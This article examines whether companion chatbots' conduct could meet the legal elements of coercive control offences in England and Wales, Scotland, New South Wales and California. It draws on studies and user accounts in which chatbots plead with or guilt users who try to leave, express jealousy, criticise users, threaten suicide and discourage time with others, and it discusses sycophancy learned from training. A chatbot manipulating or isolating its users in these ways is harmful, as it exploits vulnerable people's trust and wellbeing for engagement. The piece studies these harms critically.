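# Could a chatbot's conduct meet the legal definition of coercive control?

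## What is coercive control, and why is the question asked of chatbots?

Coercive control is a sustained pattern of conduct by which one person dominates another, through isolation, regulation of daily life, intimidation or enforced dependence. Domestic abuse researchers developed the idea to describe relationships in which the harm comes from the whole pattern and may be barely visible in any one incident. The UK Parliament made such conduct between partners or relatives a crime in England and Wales in section 76 of the Serious Crime Act 2015, and the Scottish Parliament created a broader offence of domestic abuse in 2018.

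More recently, some lawyers and researchers have used the term "coercive control" to describe the conduct of chatbots, computer programs that converse in ordinary language. Their examples include chatbots that professed love for users, discouraged them from confiding in their families or pleaded with them not to leave. To show that such conduct meets the legal definition, a prosecutor would have to prove several separate elements, which legislators wrote with human couples and families in mind.

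### The trouble with judging single incidents

Criminal law dealt mainly with assaults, a limitation that the concept of coercive control was meant to correct. Police asked what had happened on a given night and how badly someone had been injured. *Coercive Control* (Stark and Hester, 2019) describes the results of this approach in Northumberland, in the north of England, where Hester had studied policing. More than 96 per cent of police calls about domestic abuse there led to no conviction or punishment. Many of the men were repeat offenders, but officers treated each complaint as new, and a man was no more likely to face a criminal sanction after his fiftieth offence than after his first.

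National statistics also obscured repeated violence. The official crime survey capped the number of reported crimes it counted at six. When Walby, Towers and Francis removed the cap in 2014, they found that violent crime against women had been rising since 2009 because a growing share of women suffered many attacks.

Victims described the abuse as more continuous than a series of assaults. In surveys across many countries, large majorities of women named restriction and isolation as abuse, including limits on their time, spending, diet and social life. Abusive men in counselling tended to speak of separate events, so each one could pass as "not that bad".

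Evan Stark, an American sociologist and forensic social worker, built the best-known theory of this experience in a 2007 book. He defines coercion as using force or threats to bring about or prevent a particular response, and control as "structural forms of deprivation, exploitation, and command that compel obedience indirectly". A man who holds the money and decides whom his partner may see, for example, does not need a new threat each time he wants compliance. Stark calls the combination of coercion and control a "condition of unfreedom", which the victim experiences as entrapment.

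This makes coercive control a crime against liberty. In *Response to the NSW Government Consultation on Coercive Control*, a submission to an Australian inquiry, Stark and Wiener (2021) class it with kidnapping and describe a continuing course of conduct, which the law judges as a whole. Slaps, insults and questions about where someone has been may look minor one by one, but Stark and Wiener argue that these acts do serious harm as part of such a pattern.

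Physical violence is common in coercive control but not essential to it. Stark and Hester cite a study of 965 separated couples in Arizona. Of the women who reported forced sex, escalating violence or threats to their lives after separation, 80 per cent had experienced moderate to high coercive control but little or no physical violence during the marriage. In Finland, older women whose partners had last assaulted them an average of ten years earlier reported more fear and depression than younger women whose partners still assaulted them. These findings matter for chatbots because a chatbot cannot strike anyone, so a theory that required violence would rule it out. The comparison is limited, however, because every controller in these studies was a person who could have used force even where he did not.

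Stark's theory is also about inequality between men and women. He accepts that coercive control occurs in other relationships, and a British survey of 746 LGBT people by Donovan and Hester found it among same-sex couples. But Stark argues that a man's control of a woman differs in how far its scope and consequences depend on discrimination outside the relationship. A man can turn expectations about how a wife should cook, dress or keep house into rules, and many people will see nothing odd in them. Some critics reject this account for same-sex couples. Others doubt that police and courts can easily move from treating a crime as an act at a single moment to treating it as a pattern stretched over years.

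Stark and Hester regard it as a mistake to equate coercive control with psychological abuse. The Advocates for Human Rights' *Coercive Control* (2012), a summary of Stark's argument, recommends that domestic violence laws drop the term "psychological violence" and target coercive and controlling behaviour, because the looser term had led to the arrest of victims. Manipulative and hurtful behaviour by a partner or a chatbot is therefore not coercive control unless it is part of a pattern that takes away the other person's freedom.

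### The UK government's two definitions

After a public consultation in 2012, the British government adopted coercive control as the basis of its policy on domestic abuse. The Home Office's *New definition of domestic violence* announced the change and described coercive control as "a systematic pattern of abuse and control". The department's *Circular 003/2013* gives the fuller wording, which defines two kinds of behaviour separately.

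The circular defines controlling behaviour as acts "designed to make a person subordinate and/or dependent" by cutting them off from sources of support, exploiting their resources and abilities for personal gain, taking away what they need to live independently, resist or leave, and regulating their everyday behaviour. It defines coercive behaviour as one or more acts of assault, threats, humiliation, intimidation or other abuse "used to harm, punish, or frighten" the victim.

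The definition of controlling behaviour does not mention violence, and much of it could describe things done entirely in words. Both definitions refer to purpose, though, in the phrases "designed to" and "used to". They are also part of a wider definition that covers only people aged 16 or over who are, or have been, intimate partners or family members. The circular said that it did not change legislation, and its wording guided public services without creating an offence. Parliament later created one, but *Controlling or coercive behaviour* (2023), the UK government's guidance to police and other agencies, cites research that officers were still more experienced in responding to incidents, particularly of physical violence, than to patterns of abuse.

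### How a chatbot comes to have a pattern

A chatbot's conduct is comparable to coercive control only if it persists towards the same person over weeks or months, so one possessive message would not be enough. *Invisible No More* (McGlynn, McDermott and colleagues, 2026), a British study of chatbots and violence against women and girls, identifies several features of current products that can lead to such persistent conduct.

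A chatbot's persona is the character it presents, and it keeps the chatbot's manner consistent. Either the provider (the company that offers the chatbot to the public) or a user can write it. On some platforms, a persona is a "character card", a portable file that specifies personality, dialogue style and attitude to relationships, and that any compatible model can use. Memory links the persona to one user. A language model by itself keeps nothing between conversations, so the provider's software stores earlier exchanges, or notes on them, and gives that text to the model in later sessions. The chatbot can therefore bring up a family quarrel long after the user first mentioned it.

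After a model has learned from a large body of text, developers adjust it with human feedback. People judge its replies, and training makes the kinds they favour more likely. Because people often favour agreement, the model learns sycophancy, a tendency to agree with and flatter its user even when this is inaccurate or harmful. McGlynn and colleagues consider sycophancy a structural result of training on approval. Instructions alone do not remove it, and it can return when later training changes the balance of rewards. Luka, the company that makes the companion app Replika, acknowledges that the app's feedback system "can cause the model to prioritize likability over accuracy".

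Sycophancy could contribute to control indirectly. If a user complains every evening that his friends do not understand him, and the chatbot agrees each time, the complaint may become a reason to stop seeing them. But a controlling partner also criticises and lays down rules, whereas a sycophantic chatbot defers to the user, so sycophancy alone would not explain a chatbot that demanded loyalty.

Design for engagement comes closer. Providers can use measures of engagement and users' ratings to keep adjusting a model after release. Some companion apps also answer a user's goodbye with guilt or pleading, which McGlynn and colleagues attribute to design choices made to keep people talking.

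The usual safeguards are poorly suited to catching such a pattern, for much the same reason the police were. Content filters generally assess one message at a time, and each message may fall below the threshold even when the conversation as a whole is clearly harmful. Replika reports that its safety training method "worked reasonably well in short contexts", but McGlynn and colleagues point out that the company makes no such claim for long ones. Their analysis relies on what companies publish, so it cannot rule out that companies monitor whole conversations internally.

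These features are strongest in companion chatbots, which providers design or market for friendship, romance or emotional support. Replika, for example, asks users to choose a type of relationship, expresses emotions and presents itself as always available. Sycophancy is harder to recognise as a fault in such a product because agreement looks like good service. General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT answer questions and help with tasks on almost any subject, and any relationship with the user is incidental. Character.AI belongs to a related group of platforms where users write and share personas. These categories describe how the products are designed better than how people use them. About one in three British adults have reportedly used AI for emotional support or social interaction in the past year, and one of the most serious accounts of a chatbot encouraging a teenager's isolation concerns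 ChatGPT.

### Abuse that a chatbot drives and abuse that it enables

McGlynn and colleagues classify the harms by the chatbot's role. In chatbot-driven abuse, the chatbot initiates the abuse and its user may be the target, as when a companion app keeps making sexual advances to someone who has told it to stop. In chatbot-enabled abuse, the user is the abuser and the chatbot provides advice or encouragement, such as advice on how to stalk a former partner. They also identify chatbot-simulated abuse, in which the user and chatbot act out abusive scenes together, and chatbot-normalising abuse, in which the chatbot excuses or trivialises violence.

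The question of whether a chatbot could coercively control its user concerns only chatbot-driven abuse. If a man uses a chatbot to help him control his wife, there is already a human to prosecute under section 76.

A chatbot's user may also be the victim of a controlling partner. In *Same violence, different answer*, Chang, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch (2026) gave seven models a scripted request in nine languages. In the script, a woman whose boyfriend wanted to track her location asked for help with a letter apologising for having refused. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 never wrote the letter. The other five models together refused more than three times as often in English as in Chinese. Writing such a letter reinforces the boyfriend's control and is a serious failure, but he remains the controller, so the experiment measures how well a chatbot recognises coercive control by someone else.

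The boundary of chatbot-driven abuse is unclear. McGlynn and colleagues define it as abuse "without particular prompting from the user", but most of what a chatbot writes is a response to the user, who may also have written its persona. Jealousy from a character the user scripted as a jealous lover is weaker evidence of chatbot-driven abuse than jealousy from an assistant that nobody asked to be jealous. McGlynn and colleagues accept that their types of abuse overlap. They give the example of a companion app notification that proposes a roleplay, which could be both sexual harassment by the chatbot and the start of a simulated scene.

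### Who has called it coercive control

Susie Alegre, a human rights barrister, wrote in *Against the Corporate Capture of Human Connection* (2024) that the boom in companion AI was "more akin to corporate coercive control than a tech-enabled cure for loneliness". The word "corporate" makes the company the controller. She was drawing an analogy and did not claim that anyone had committed the offence of coercive control. She argued that chatbots try to separate users from the people they love. A Character.AI chatbot told Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old who later took his own life, to "Stay loyal to me" and to turn away other women. Microsoft's Bing chatbot told Kevin Roose, a journalist, that he did not love his wife. Alegre drew these cases from lawsuits and press reports, which can show that such messages occur but not how often. She proposed banning the sale of AI designed to replace human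 emotional relationships.

McGlynn and colleagues go further and apply the term to chatbots' behaviour, listing replies such as "I exist solely for you, remember?" as examples of "chatbot-driven coercive control". They compare the chatbots' early declarations of affection with "love-bombing", an abuser's use of excessive attention to create dependency. Knox and colleagues had likened some chatbot interactions to "toxic human relationships", and McGlynn and colleagues see signs of domestic abuse in the same behaviour. Elsewhere they are more cautious, saying that they aim to draw attention to similarities and to conduct that would be a red flag between two people.

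Some of the similarities are weaker than others. McGlynn and colleagues observe that chatbots' manipulation intensifies when users try to leave, and that women are in most danger when they leave an abusive partner. But the women risk homicide and serious injury, while the studies of departing users recorded only messages. The research behind the description is also at an early stage. A search returned 2,345 studies, of which 16 were relevant, six of them on Replika alone. The team interviewed 15 experts but no victims.

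Stark's account of inequality fits chatbots even less well. Most users of companion apps are currently men, and the chatbots that harass them often present as female. McGlynn and colleagues, writing about sexual harassment, answer that the gendered harm lies in the roles built into the product, such as that of a woman who is always sexually available. That is a plausible criticism of what users learn about women from these products, but it does not show that a man using one is in the subordinate position Stark describes.

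McGlynn and colleagues are much less convinced by the comparison as a legal claim. They find that parts of the section 76 offence capture chatbot-driven abuse "quite neatly", especially the repeated controlling behaviour and its serious effect on the victim. But they doubt that the offence applies, because it also requires a personal connection between offender and victim. They think the law is unlikely to call a relationship with a chatbot personal or intimate, and that doing so may be inappropriate. They recommend a new offence of dangerous deployment of a chatbot, aimed at the company or person that releases it.

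## What must be proved under coercive control laws?

The elements of an offence are the things a prosecutor must prove, and the charge fails if any one is missing. The close fit McGlynn and colleagues found with parts of section 76 is therefore not enough, because the relationship, the offender and the offender's state of mind must fit too.

Laws combine these elements differently, so conduct that falls outside one law may come closer to meeting another. Section 76 of the Serious Crime Act 2015 applies in England and Wales. The Domestic Abuse (Scotland) Act 2018 criminalises a course of abusive behaviour towards a partner or ex-partner. In Australia, New South Wales's *Crimes Legislation Amendment (Coercive Control) Act 2022* added a comparable offence, section 54D, to the state's Crimes Act 1900 from 1 July 2024. Section 6320 of California's Family Code is a civil rule that allows a court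 to issue a protective order on grounds that include coercive control.

| Element | England and Wales, section 76 | Scotland, sections 1 and 2 | New South Wales, section 54D | California, section 6320 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct | "Controlling or coercive" behaviour, with no definition or list in the section | Violence, threats or intimidation, or behaviour with a "relevant effect" as its purpose or likely result; open list | Violence, threats, intimidation, coercion or control; open list of examples | Behaviour that unreasonably interferes with free will and personal liberty; open list of examples |
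| Repetition | Repeated or continuous | At least two occasions | Repeated or continuous | A pattern |
| Relationship | Current or former spouses, fiancés and intimate partners; relatives; co-parents | Partners and ex-partners | Current or former intimate partners; the offender must be an adult | Close relatives, current or former dating partners, household members |
| Effect on the victim | An actual serious effect | Likely physical or psychological harm | Likely fear of violence, or likely serious impact on daily activities | Interference in purpose or in effect |
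| Mental element | Knew or ought to have known of the serious effect | Intent to cause harm, or recklessness | Intent to coerce or control | None, if the behaviour has the effect |
| Defence | Belief in acting in the victim's best interests, plus reasonable behaviour | Reasonable behaviour | Reasonable behaviour | No separate defence, but the interference must be unreasonable |
| Maximum penalty | 5 years in prison | 14 years in prison | 7 years in prison | A protective order |

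None of these laws contains a closed list of behaviours. The novelty of a chatbot's conduct would not defeat a case by itself.

### Section 76 and its guidance

Because section 76 does not define "controlling" or "coercive", police and other investigators rely on examples in the UK government's statutory guidance. Many of these depend on physical access to the victim or a shared household, such as blocking doors, destroying immigration documents or withholding medication. Others need only words, such as criticising the victim's choice of friends, undermining or manipulating the victim, and making the victim account for their time. The examples may change, as *Domestic Abuse*, a written answer to Parliament (Phillips, 2026), promised updated guidance by the end of 2026.

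In the guidance, "repeatedly" means on two or more occasions and "continuously" means on an ongoing basis. Section 76 sets no maximum gap between incidents. Two incidents ten years apart would probably not be enough, but according to the guidance, case law shows that incidents on birthdays and anniversaries can amount to the offence. Repetition would probably be the easiest element to prove against a chatbot that someone talks to every day.

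One of the guidance's case studies, with names changed, shows how the elements fit together. After a car accident, Ewa lived with chronic pain and often needed a wheelchair. When she could not do the housework to her partner Piotr's standard, he hid her medication or refused to collect her prescription. Sometimes he took her wheelchair to work as a "punishment", so that she could not leave the house. He later offered to help with her care in return for sex. Piotr was eventually charged with controlling or coercive behaviour. The two were clearly in a relationship, his conduct continued over time, it affected Ewa severely, and any reasonable person in his position would have known its effect. But much of Piotr's power came from physically controlling things Ewa needed, and a chatbot does not have that kind of control.

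The guidance also describes controlling or coercive behaviour as "intentional", but section 76 does not require intention. It requires that the offender knows or "ought to know" that the behaviour will have a serious effect. A person ought to know whatever a reasonable person with the same information would know. A prosecutor in a chatbot case would therefore not have to show that anyone set out to dominate the user.

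Section 76 does not set a general minimum age for the victim, although the definition of domestic abuse in the later Domestic Abuse Act 2021 covers only people aged 16 or over. The only age-based exception is for someone, such as a parent, who has legal responsibility for a victim under 16. A chatbot user's youth would therefore not by itself rule out the offence.

The accused has a defence if they believed they were acting in the victim's best interests and their behaviour was reasonable in all the circumstances. A woman who hid the car keys from a husband with dementia might rely on this defence. A provider might similarly argue that a companion chatbot's constant attention was good for a lonely user, but the defence would fail if the behaviour was unreasonable. Once there is enough evidence to raise the defence, the prosecution must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. The defence is not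 available for behaviour that makes the victim fear violence.

### What "serious effect" means

Behaviour has a "serious effect" under section 76 if it causes the victim to fear, on at least two occasions, that someone will use violence against them. The effect is also serious if the victim suffers "serious alarm or distress" and this substantially disrupts what they normally do each day.

The violence test covers only violence against the victim. If a companion chatbot said it would harm itself when the user left, the user might be very upset but would not fear for their own safety. Most chatbot cases would therefore probably depend on alarm or distress.

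Under that test, the behaviour must cause serious alarm or distress, which must then disrupt the victim's life. The guidance's examples of a serious effect include worsening mental health, changes to how someone socialises, social isolation and feeling unable to do things they used to enjoy.

Suppose a man leaves his football team and stops answering his friends because he would rather talk to a companion chatbot. His daily life has changed a great deal, but if he is happy with the change, it is hard to say that the chatbot has caused him serious alarm or distress. If he instead stays away from football because the chatbot's accusations of disloyalty make him too anxious to go, both parts of the test could be met.

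According to the guidance, a serious effect may not be obvious, since a victim may not appear distressed and may understand the abuse only later. This would help a prosecutor whose witness had hidden their distress or had not recognised its cause, but not if the witness had felt no alarm or distress at all. A product that isolates people in a way they find pleasant could therefore fall outside the offence.

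### Scotland's five relevant effects

The Scottish Act defines abusive behaviour more fully. It includes behaviour towards a partner or ex-partner that is violent, threatening or intimidating. It also includes behaviour that has at least one of five "relevant effects" as its purpose, or that a reasonable person would consider likely to have one:

- making the victim dependent on, or subordinate to, the offender;
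- isolating the victim from friends, relatives or other sources of support;
- controlling, regulating or monitoring the victim's day-to-day activities;
- depriving the victim of freedom of action, or restricting it;
- frightening, humiliating, degrading or punishing the victim.

This list is much closer to academic descriptions of coercive control than the bare wording of section 76. The official *Domestic Abuse (Scotland) Act 2018 Explanatory Notes* (2018) confirm that a court can also decide that behaviour was abusive in a way not listed.

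Many of the notes' examples involve a household, such as forcing the victim to leave a job, refusing to let friends visit, deciding what the victim may wear or insisting on coming to medical appointments. But the examples of frightening and humiliating behaviour include abusive name-calling, threats of self-harm and "mind games" that cause victims to doubt their sanity, all of which a person could do by text message. The Act itself defines behaviour to include "saying or otherwise communicating something", so no physical act is needed.

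A relevant effect is not enough for a conviction. The prosecution must also prove that a reasonable person would consider the whole course of behaviour likely to cause the victim physical or psychological harm, and that the accused intended such harm or was reckless about it. Psychological harm includes fear, alarm and distress.

The reasonable person considers the likely effect on this particular victim. According to the notes, a court can take account of the victim's vulnerabilities, even if the same behaviour would be unlikely to harm most people. That could be important for someone who was already lonely or mentally ill when they started using a chatbot.

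The Act covers behaviour outside the UK only if the accused is a UK national or habitually lives in Scotland. This could be an obstacle if a foreign company runs the chatbot, although it is unclear where a conversation between a user in Glasgow and a computer in another country takes place.

### Actual harm and likely harm

The most important difference for evidence is whether the prosecution must prove that the behaviour affected the victim. In England and Wales, it must prove a serious effect. In Scotland, the offence can be committed without causing harm or any of the relevant effects, although either side may present evidence about them.

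New South Wales also uses a test of likely harm. The prosecution must prove that a reasonable person would consider the conduct likely to cause fear of violence, or "a serious adverse impact on the capacity" of the other person to engage in ordinary day-to-day activities. The Judicial Commission of NSW's *Abusive behaviour towards intimate partners*, a suggested direction for judges to give juries, explains that the prosecution does not have to prove what the other person thought or how the conduct affected them.

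A chatbot case in England or Wales would therefore need evidence about the user's life, perhaps from the user, relatives or a doctor. In Scotland or New South Wales, much of the evidence of harm could come from the conversations and the circumstances in which the user had them.

The New South Wales test also does not require distress. The man who happily left his football team might meet it if a reasonable person thought the chatbot's conduct likely to damage his capacity to take part in ordinary life. A court would still have to distinguish a loss of capacity from a change in preference.

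The conduct must also involve violence, threats, intimidation, coercion or control. The New South Wales Act lists examples of abusive behaviour, including financial abuse, tracking someone's communications and preventing them from staying connected with family or friends. The Judicial Commission suggests telling jurors that to "control" someone is to exercise restraint or direction over them, or to dominate or have command over them. Influencing a user's plans would probably not be enough.

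Jurors assess all the behaviour together, and there is no minimum number of incidents. The prosecution must describe the kinds of behaviour and the period in which they occurred, but it does not have to prove every detail of each incident. This approach suits a relationship made up of thousands of messages, as one with a chatbot may be.

The New South Wales test of harm is easier to meet because likely harm is enough, but the accused must also have intended the course of conduct to coerce or control the other person. England and Wales require actual harm, though an offender who did not know about it can still be guilty if they "ought to know" about it. If a chatbot isolated its user as an unplanned result of its training, the New South Wales offence could fail for lack of intent.

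### California's "purpose or effect"

California's law comes closest to removing the problem of intent. The Center for Health Journalism's *How California's Coercive Control Law Could Help Women Manipulated by Partners* reports that the legislature added coercive control to the Family Code in 2020, one month after Hawaii added it to its criminal statutes.

Section 6320, as updated on 1 January 2026 and published on the American statute website Public.Law, defines coercive control as a pattern of behaviour that unreasonably interferes, "in purpose or effect", with someone's liberty and free will. Its examples are isolation, deprivation of basic necessities, control or monitoring of a person's daily life, compulsion by force or intimidation, and reproductive coercion. Since either purpose or effect is enough, a court could find coercive control without deciding what anyone intended.

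The section treats coercive control as a way of "disturbing the peace" of another person, meaning conduct that destroys their mental or emotional calm. Someone can do this directly or through a third party, by any means, including online accounts, text messages and internet-connected devices. This wording clearly covers a man who harasses his former wife through her smart speaker, but it does not make the speaker or its software a party to the case.

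Unlike a conviction, a protective order is a civil remedy and does not require proof beyond reasonable doubt. Section 6320 allows a judge to issue one before hearing from the other side, so as to stop the behaviour quickly. But according to Thurman Arnold, a California law firm, the rule applies only within certain relationships, such as those between close family members, current or former dating partners and people who share a household. California's broad definition would not help a chatbot user who could not establish such a relationship.

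### The relationship requirement

All four laws require a relationship, although section 76 covers more relationships than the Scottish and New South Wales offences. It includes relatives and people who have been parents to the same child, and since April 2023 it has applied to former partners and relatives who do not live together. In New South Wales, an intimate personal relationship need not be sexual. The Scottish court accepts the relationship stated in the charge unless the defence challenges it, but anyone accused over a chatbot's conduct would surely challenge it. None of these laws addresses whether a user and a chatbot could have an "intimate personal relationship".

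The relationship requirement also excludes some human groups that can isolate and dominate people. In January 2026, a member of the UK Parliament asked whether the government had considered extending the definition in the Serious Crime Act to extremist groups, cults and gangs. Jones (2026), a Home Office minister, replied in *Domestic Abuse* that the law's explicit purpose was to address behaviour between people who are "personally connected". If section 76 excludes a cult leader who is neither a relative nor a partner of his followers, domination alone will not bring a chatbot within it.

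New South Wales may reconsider this limit. Its Act requires the government to review the offence after two years, which passed in July 2026. The government must consider whether the offence should cover relationships other than intimate ones, and whether recklessness should be enough instead of intent. Either change would remove an obstacle to a case about a chatbot, though the Act does not mention chatbots as a reason for the review.

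### Charges and convictions

Police in England and Wales recorded 56,123 coercive control offences in the year to March 2026, up from 4,246 in the year to March 2017 and 41,626 in the year to March 2022 (Office for National Statistics (ONS), *Domestic abuse prevalence and trends*, 2026). The ONS suggests that recent increases may reflect better recognition by the police. It cannot estimate how many people are victims of the offence because even its new survey questions do not fully match the legal definition.

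Prosecutions have also increased but remain far fewer than recorded offences. The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), in *Rise in coercive control charges marks a decade of progress*, counts 198 charges that reached a first court hearing in 2016, 4,955 in 2024 and 3,149 in the first half of 2025. *Domestic Abuse* (Rigby, 2025), a ministerial answer to Parliament, gives 5,254 cases for the year to March 2025, or about one for every eleven offences that police recorded in the following year. The comparison is rough because the years differ and offences recorded in one year may reach court in another.

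Older figures are similar. Shepton Mallet Nub News, a local news site in Somerset, reported that about 6 per cent of coercive control offences recorded in the year to March 2023 led to a charge. It put the conviction rate for those charged at 52 to 60 per cent, citing government data.

Charging rates are low for crime in general, not just for coercive control. The Home Office's *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2025 to 2026* (2026) reports that 7.3 per cent of all offences against individual victims, businesses and other organisations led to a charge or summons. But police closed 40.9 per cent of those offences because they had not identified a suspect, whereas victims of coercive control usually know who the suspect is. The low charging rate for coercive control is therefore more likely to reflect trouble recognising the pattern or finding enough evidence of it. At a UK Parliament committee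 hearing, Baroness Neate said that quite a few witnesses had told the committee that police still tended to treat domestic abuse as incidents.

The latest national conviction figures cover domestic abuse of all kinds and do not show how many cases involved section 76. The ONS's *Domestic abuse in England and Wales overview* (2026) reports that 44,688 of 61,104 prosecutions, or 73.1 per cent, ended in a conviction in the year to March 2026. Of the 16,416 that did not, nearly half failed for reasons connected with the victim, such as a withdrawn statement or absence from the trial. Another 5,283 failed for other reasons, including conflicting evidence or a missing legal element, and only 2,490 were acquittals.

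Australian police have used their newer offences sparingly. In Queensland, where coercive control became an offence on 26 May 2025, police had charged 138 people by 26 April 2026, according to the Queensland Parliament's *Question on Notice No. 389* (2026). The New South Wales crime statistics bureau (BOCSAR) counted 473 recorded incidents in the first 18 months of that state's offence, according to its *Coercive Control Monitoring Report December 2025*.

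The New South Wales incidents involved four kinds of controlling behaviour on average. Police most often recorded harassment, monitoring or tracking, followed by threats or intimidation and financial abuse. In 59 per cent of incidents they also recorded another offence, such as stalking, assault or property damage. In the other 41 per cent they recorded coercive control alone, and a case about a chatbot would probably have to rely on that alone too. The figures do not show how many of those 41 per cent led to a conviction.

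Evidence of the conduct might be easier to obtain from a chatbot than from a person. One woman in the CPS's account said that her abuser "would say and do things out of earshot", so other people did not notice. A chatbot's messages usually leave a written record, so investigators might not have to rely on the user's memory. The record could show what the chatbot wrote and how often, but a prosecutor in England and Wales would still need to prove that the messages had a serious effect on the user.

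## What have chatbots been recorded doing to their users?

Chatbots have pleaded with users not to leave, criticised their clothes, asked where they were and threatened suicide. It is much harder to say how often this happens or how it affects users. The evidence comes from researchers' tests, users' reports and court documents, which have different weaknesses.

Researchers who test a chatbot choose what to send it and can count the replies. If they also randomly assign people to receive different replies, they can measure the effects, though usually only over a few minutes. Users' reports and chat logs can cover months, but the people who volunteer them may be unusual, and these records rarely include a comparison group. Court documents quote a chatbot's messages to someone who came to serious harm. If the quotations are genuine, they show that such messages occur but not how often, because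 lawyers select them to support a claim.

### Replies to a goodbye

The most systematic test examined how companion apps respond when a user tries to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, a Harvard Business School working paper by De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), covers six apps: PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.AI, Chai and Flourish. The researchers simulated users by having OpenAI's GPT-4o make small talk with each chatbot for four exchanges. They then sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now" and recorded the reply. They did this 200 times on each app, 1,200 times in all, and two of them judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative.

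They judged 59 per cent of replies manipulative on PolyBuzz, 57 per cent on Talkie, 31 per cent on Replika, 26.5 per cent on Character.AI, 13.5 per cent on Chai and none on Flourish. The study's headline figure of 37 per cent is the average for the first five apps; including Flourish would lower it to 31 per cent.

Flourish is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose. The researchers had predicted it would behave differently. Its result shows that a companion chatbot can let users leave, but one app is not enough to tell whether the cause was its business model, its instructions or something else.

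The replies also varied widely in severity. About a third of the manipulative ones only suggested that the user was leaving too soon ("You're leaving already?"), which a friend might say without wanting to control anyone. About a fifth implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot, including "I exist solely for you, remember?", which McGlynn and colleagues list as an example of coercive control. Another 13 per cent of the manipulative replies described holding the user back, as in a roleplay message where the character grabs the user's arm and says "No, you're not going." The replies about hurt and restraint, which most resemble a controlling partner's behaviour, made up about 13 per cent of all replies on the five apps.

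Most chats end without a goodbye, so that is still not the share of conversations in which a user meets such behaviour. De Freitas and colleagues found farewells in 12 to 23 per cent of real conversations from three other sources, although the rate exceeded half among some of the longest conversations.

The test also does not show a pattern towards one person, because each farewell came from a new account or a fresh conversation. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers chose popular characters at random, so some of the pleading may have come from personas that users wrote rather than from the providers' design.

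### What the pleading does to people

De Freitas and colleagues tested whether these replies work by having 1,161 adults talk for 15 minutes to a companion chatbot built on GPT-4. Each participant then sent a farewell, received one of six replies at random, and could leave at once or continue for up to ten minutes. In a later experiment, 1,137 other people read a short exchange containing one of the six replies (the neutral goodbye was slightly different) and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

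| Chatbot's reply to the farewell | Average time stayed | Average messages sent | Intention to stop using the app (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A neutral goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabbing the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Complaining that the user had not answered | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
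| "I exist solely for you" | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

All five manipulative replies kept people in the conversation longer than a neutral goodbye did. The replies were assigned at random, so they must have caused the difference. The relative increase was large, but even the most effective reply kept people for little more than a minute and a half.

Curiosity explained much of the response to the promise of "one more thing", and anger led people to write more in response to each of the five manipulative replies. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. The researchers found no sign that guilt did either, but they had not expected much guilt after one short conversation with a stranger.

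They also read 250 of the conversations in which people had written back. Three-quarters of these participants repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43 per cent were polite about it. One person whose chatbot character had grabbed them by the arm offered to come back after eight that evening.

The replies most like a controlling partner's were the ones that put people off the app. Hinting that there was more to say kept people talking longest without making them more eager to quit, although they rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. A company that wanted longer conversations would therefore have more reason to use such hints than to threaten users.

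These findings may not apply to someone who has confided in the same chatbot for a year. In another experiment, with 1,160 people, the "one more thing" reply worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen. This suggests the tactic does not need a relationship to work, but neither group had time to form one. The researchers accept that appeals to guilt might be stronger after longer or more intimate conversations.

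### Jealousy, criticism and threats

People who have had romantic relationships with chatbots describe worse behaviour. Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people from seven countries for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, all of whom had begun such a relationship between the ages of 18 and 25. Ten of the relationships were ongoing, and 13 participants also shared parts of their chat histories.

One 21-year-old woman had formed a relationship with a character on Character.AI. It began to tell her things like "You look like an idiot". When she said she was putting on a dress for a party, it told her to change because she would attract attention. When she eventually tried to end the relationship, it replied, "If you leave me, I'm gonna kill myself." She knew it was not a real person, but the threat left her afraid to try another relationship with a chatbot.

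Another user had based this character on a figure in a book who had a mental illness. The woman did not know the book, and the character had seemed like a gentleman at first. She had not asked for the abuse, but the persona may explain it better than any general tendency of the model.

A second Character.AI user, also 21, had a human boyfriend. Her chatbot asked why she had "another man", so she started calling him her "boy best friend", and the chatbot responded slightly better. When she travelled to his city, the app sent notifications to her phone asking where she was and why she was with a person instead of the chatbot. She disliked this but still made the trip, and she was still in the relationship with the chatbot at the time of the study. She gave an interview but did not share her chat history, so the wording comes from her memory.

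Other participants described constant demands for reassurance. A 20-year-old user of Maoxiang, another companion app, said her chatbot repeatedly asked whether she really loved it. During a classroom roleplay, it fixated on a male student sitting next to her. It also kept turning conversations towards sex after she objected.

On another app, BIMOBIMO, a woman's AI boyfriend "blocked" her when they argued, and she had to win him back. The arguments quickly used up her free daily messages, and then she had to pay for more. This gives the company a possible motive for such quarrels, but Chen and Hiniker had no access to its internal decisions and could not tell whether anyone had planned them.

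General-purpose chatbots produced milder versions of this behaviour. A man in a relationship with ChatGPT told it that he was tired of studying, and it replied that it wondered whether he would stop talking to it when his life improved. He immediately asked what was worrying it. Across the study, though, chatbots usually prolonged conversations in a much more ordinary way, by ending nearly every exchange with another question.

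Some replies encouraged contact with other people and discouraged it at the same time. When a Replika user said she wanted to go out and talk to people, the chatbot agreed that she should, then added, "But until then, you always have me." When another woman's parents did not want her to go to a concert, her chatbot told her they might not understand how much it meant to her, and promised to stay by her side even if others did not understand her.

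Interviews with sixteen people cannot show how common such conduct is. The researchers recruited through Reddit, Discord and the Chinese platform RedNote, and approached some people who had already posted about their experiences. Participants also chose which excerpts to share. The interviews are most useful for showing how separate messages to one person can build into a pattern, which the test of farewells could not show.

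### Replika's record up to 2023

An older collection of complaints is larger but even more selective. For *The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (2025), Zhang, Li and colleagues gathered 35,390 conversation excerpts that 10,149 people had posted to Reddit's main Replika forum between March 2017 and March 2023. They classified 2,000 by hand and used GPT-4o for the rest.

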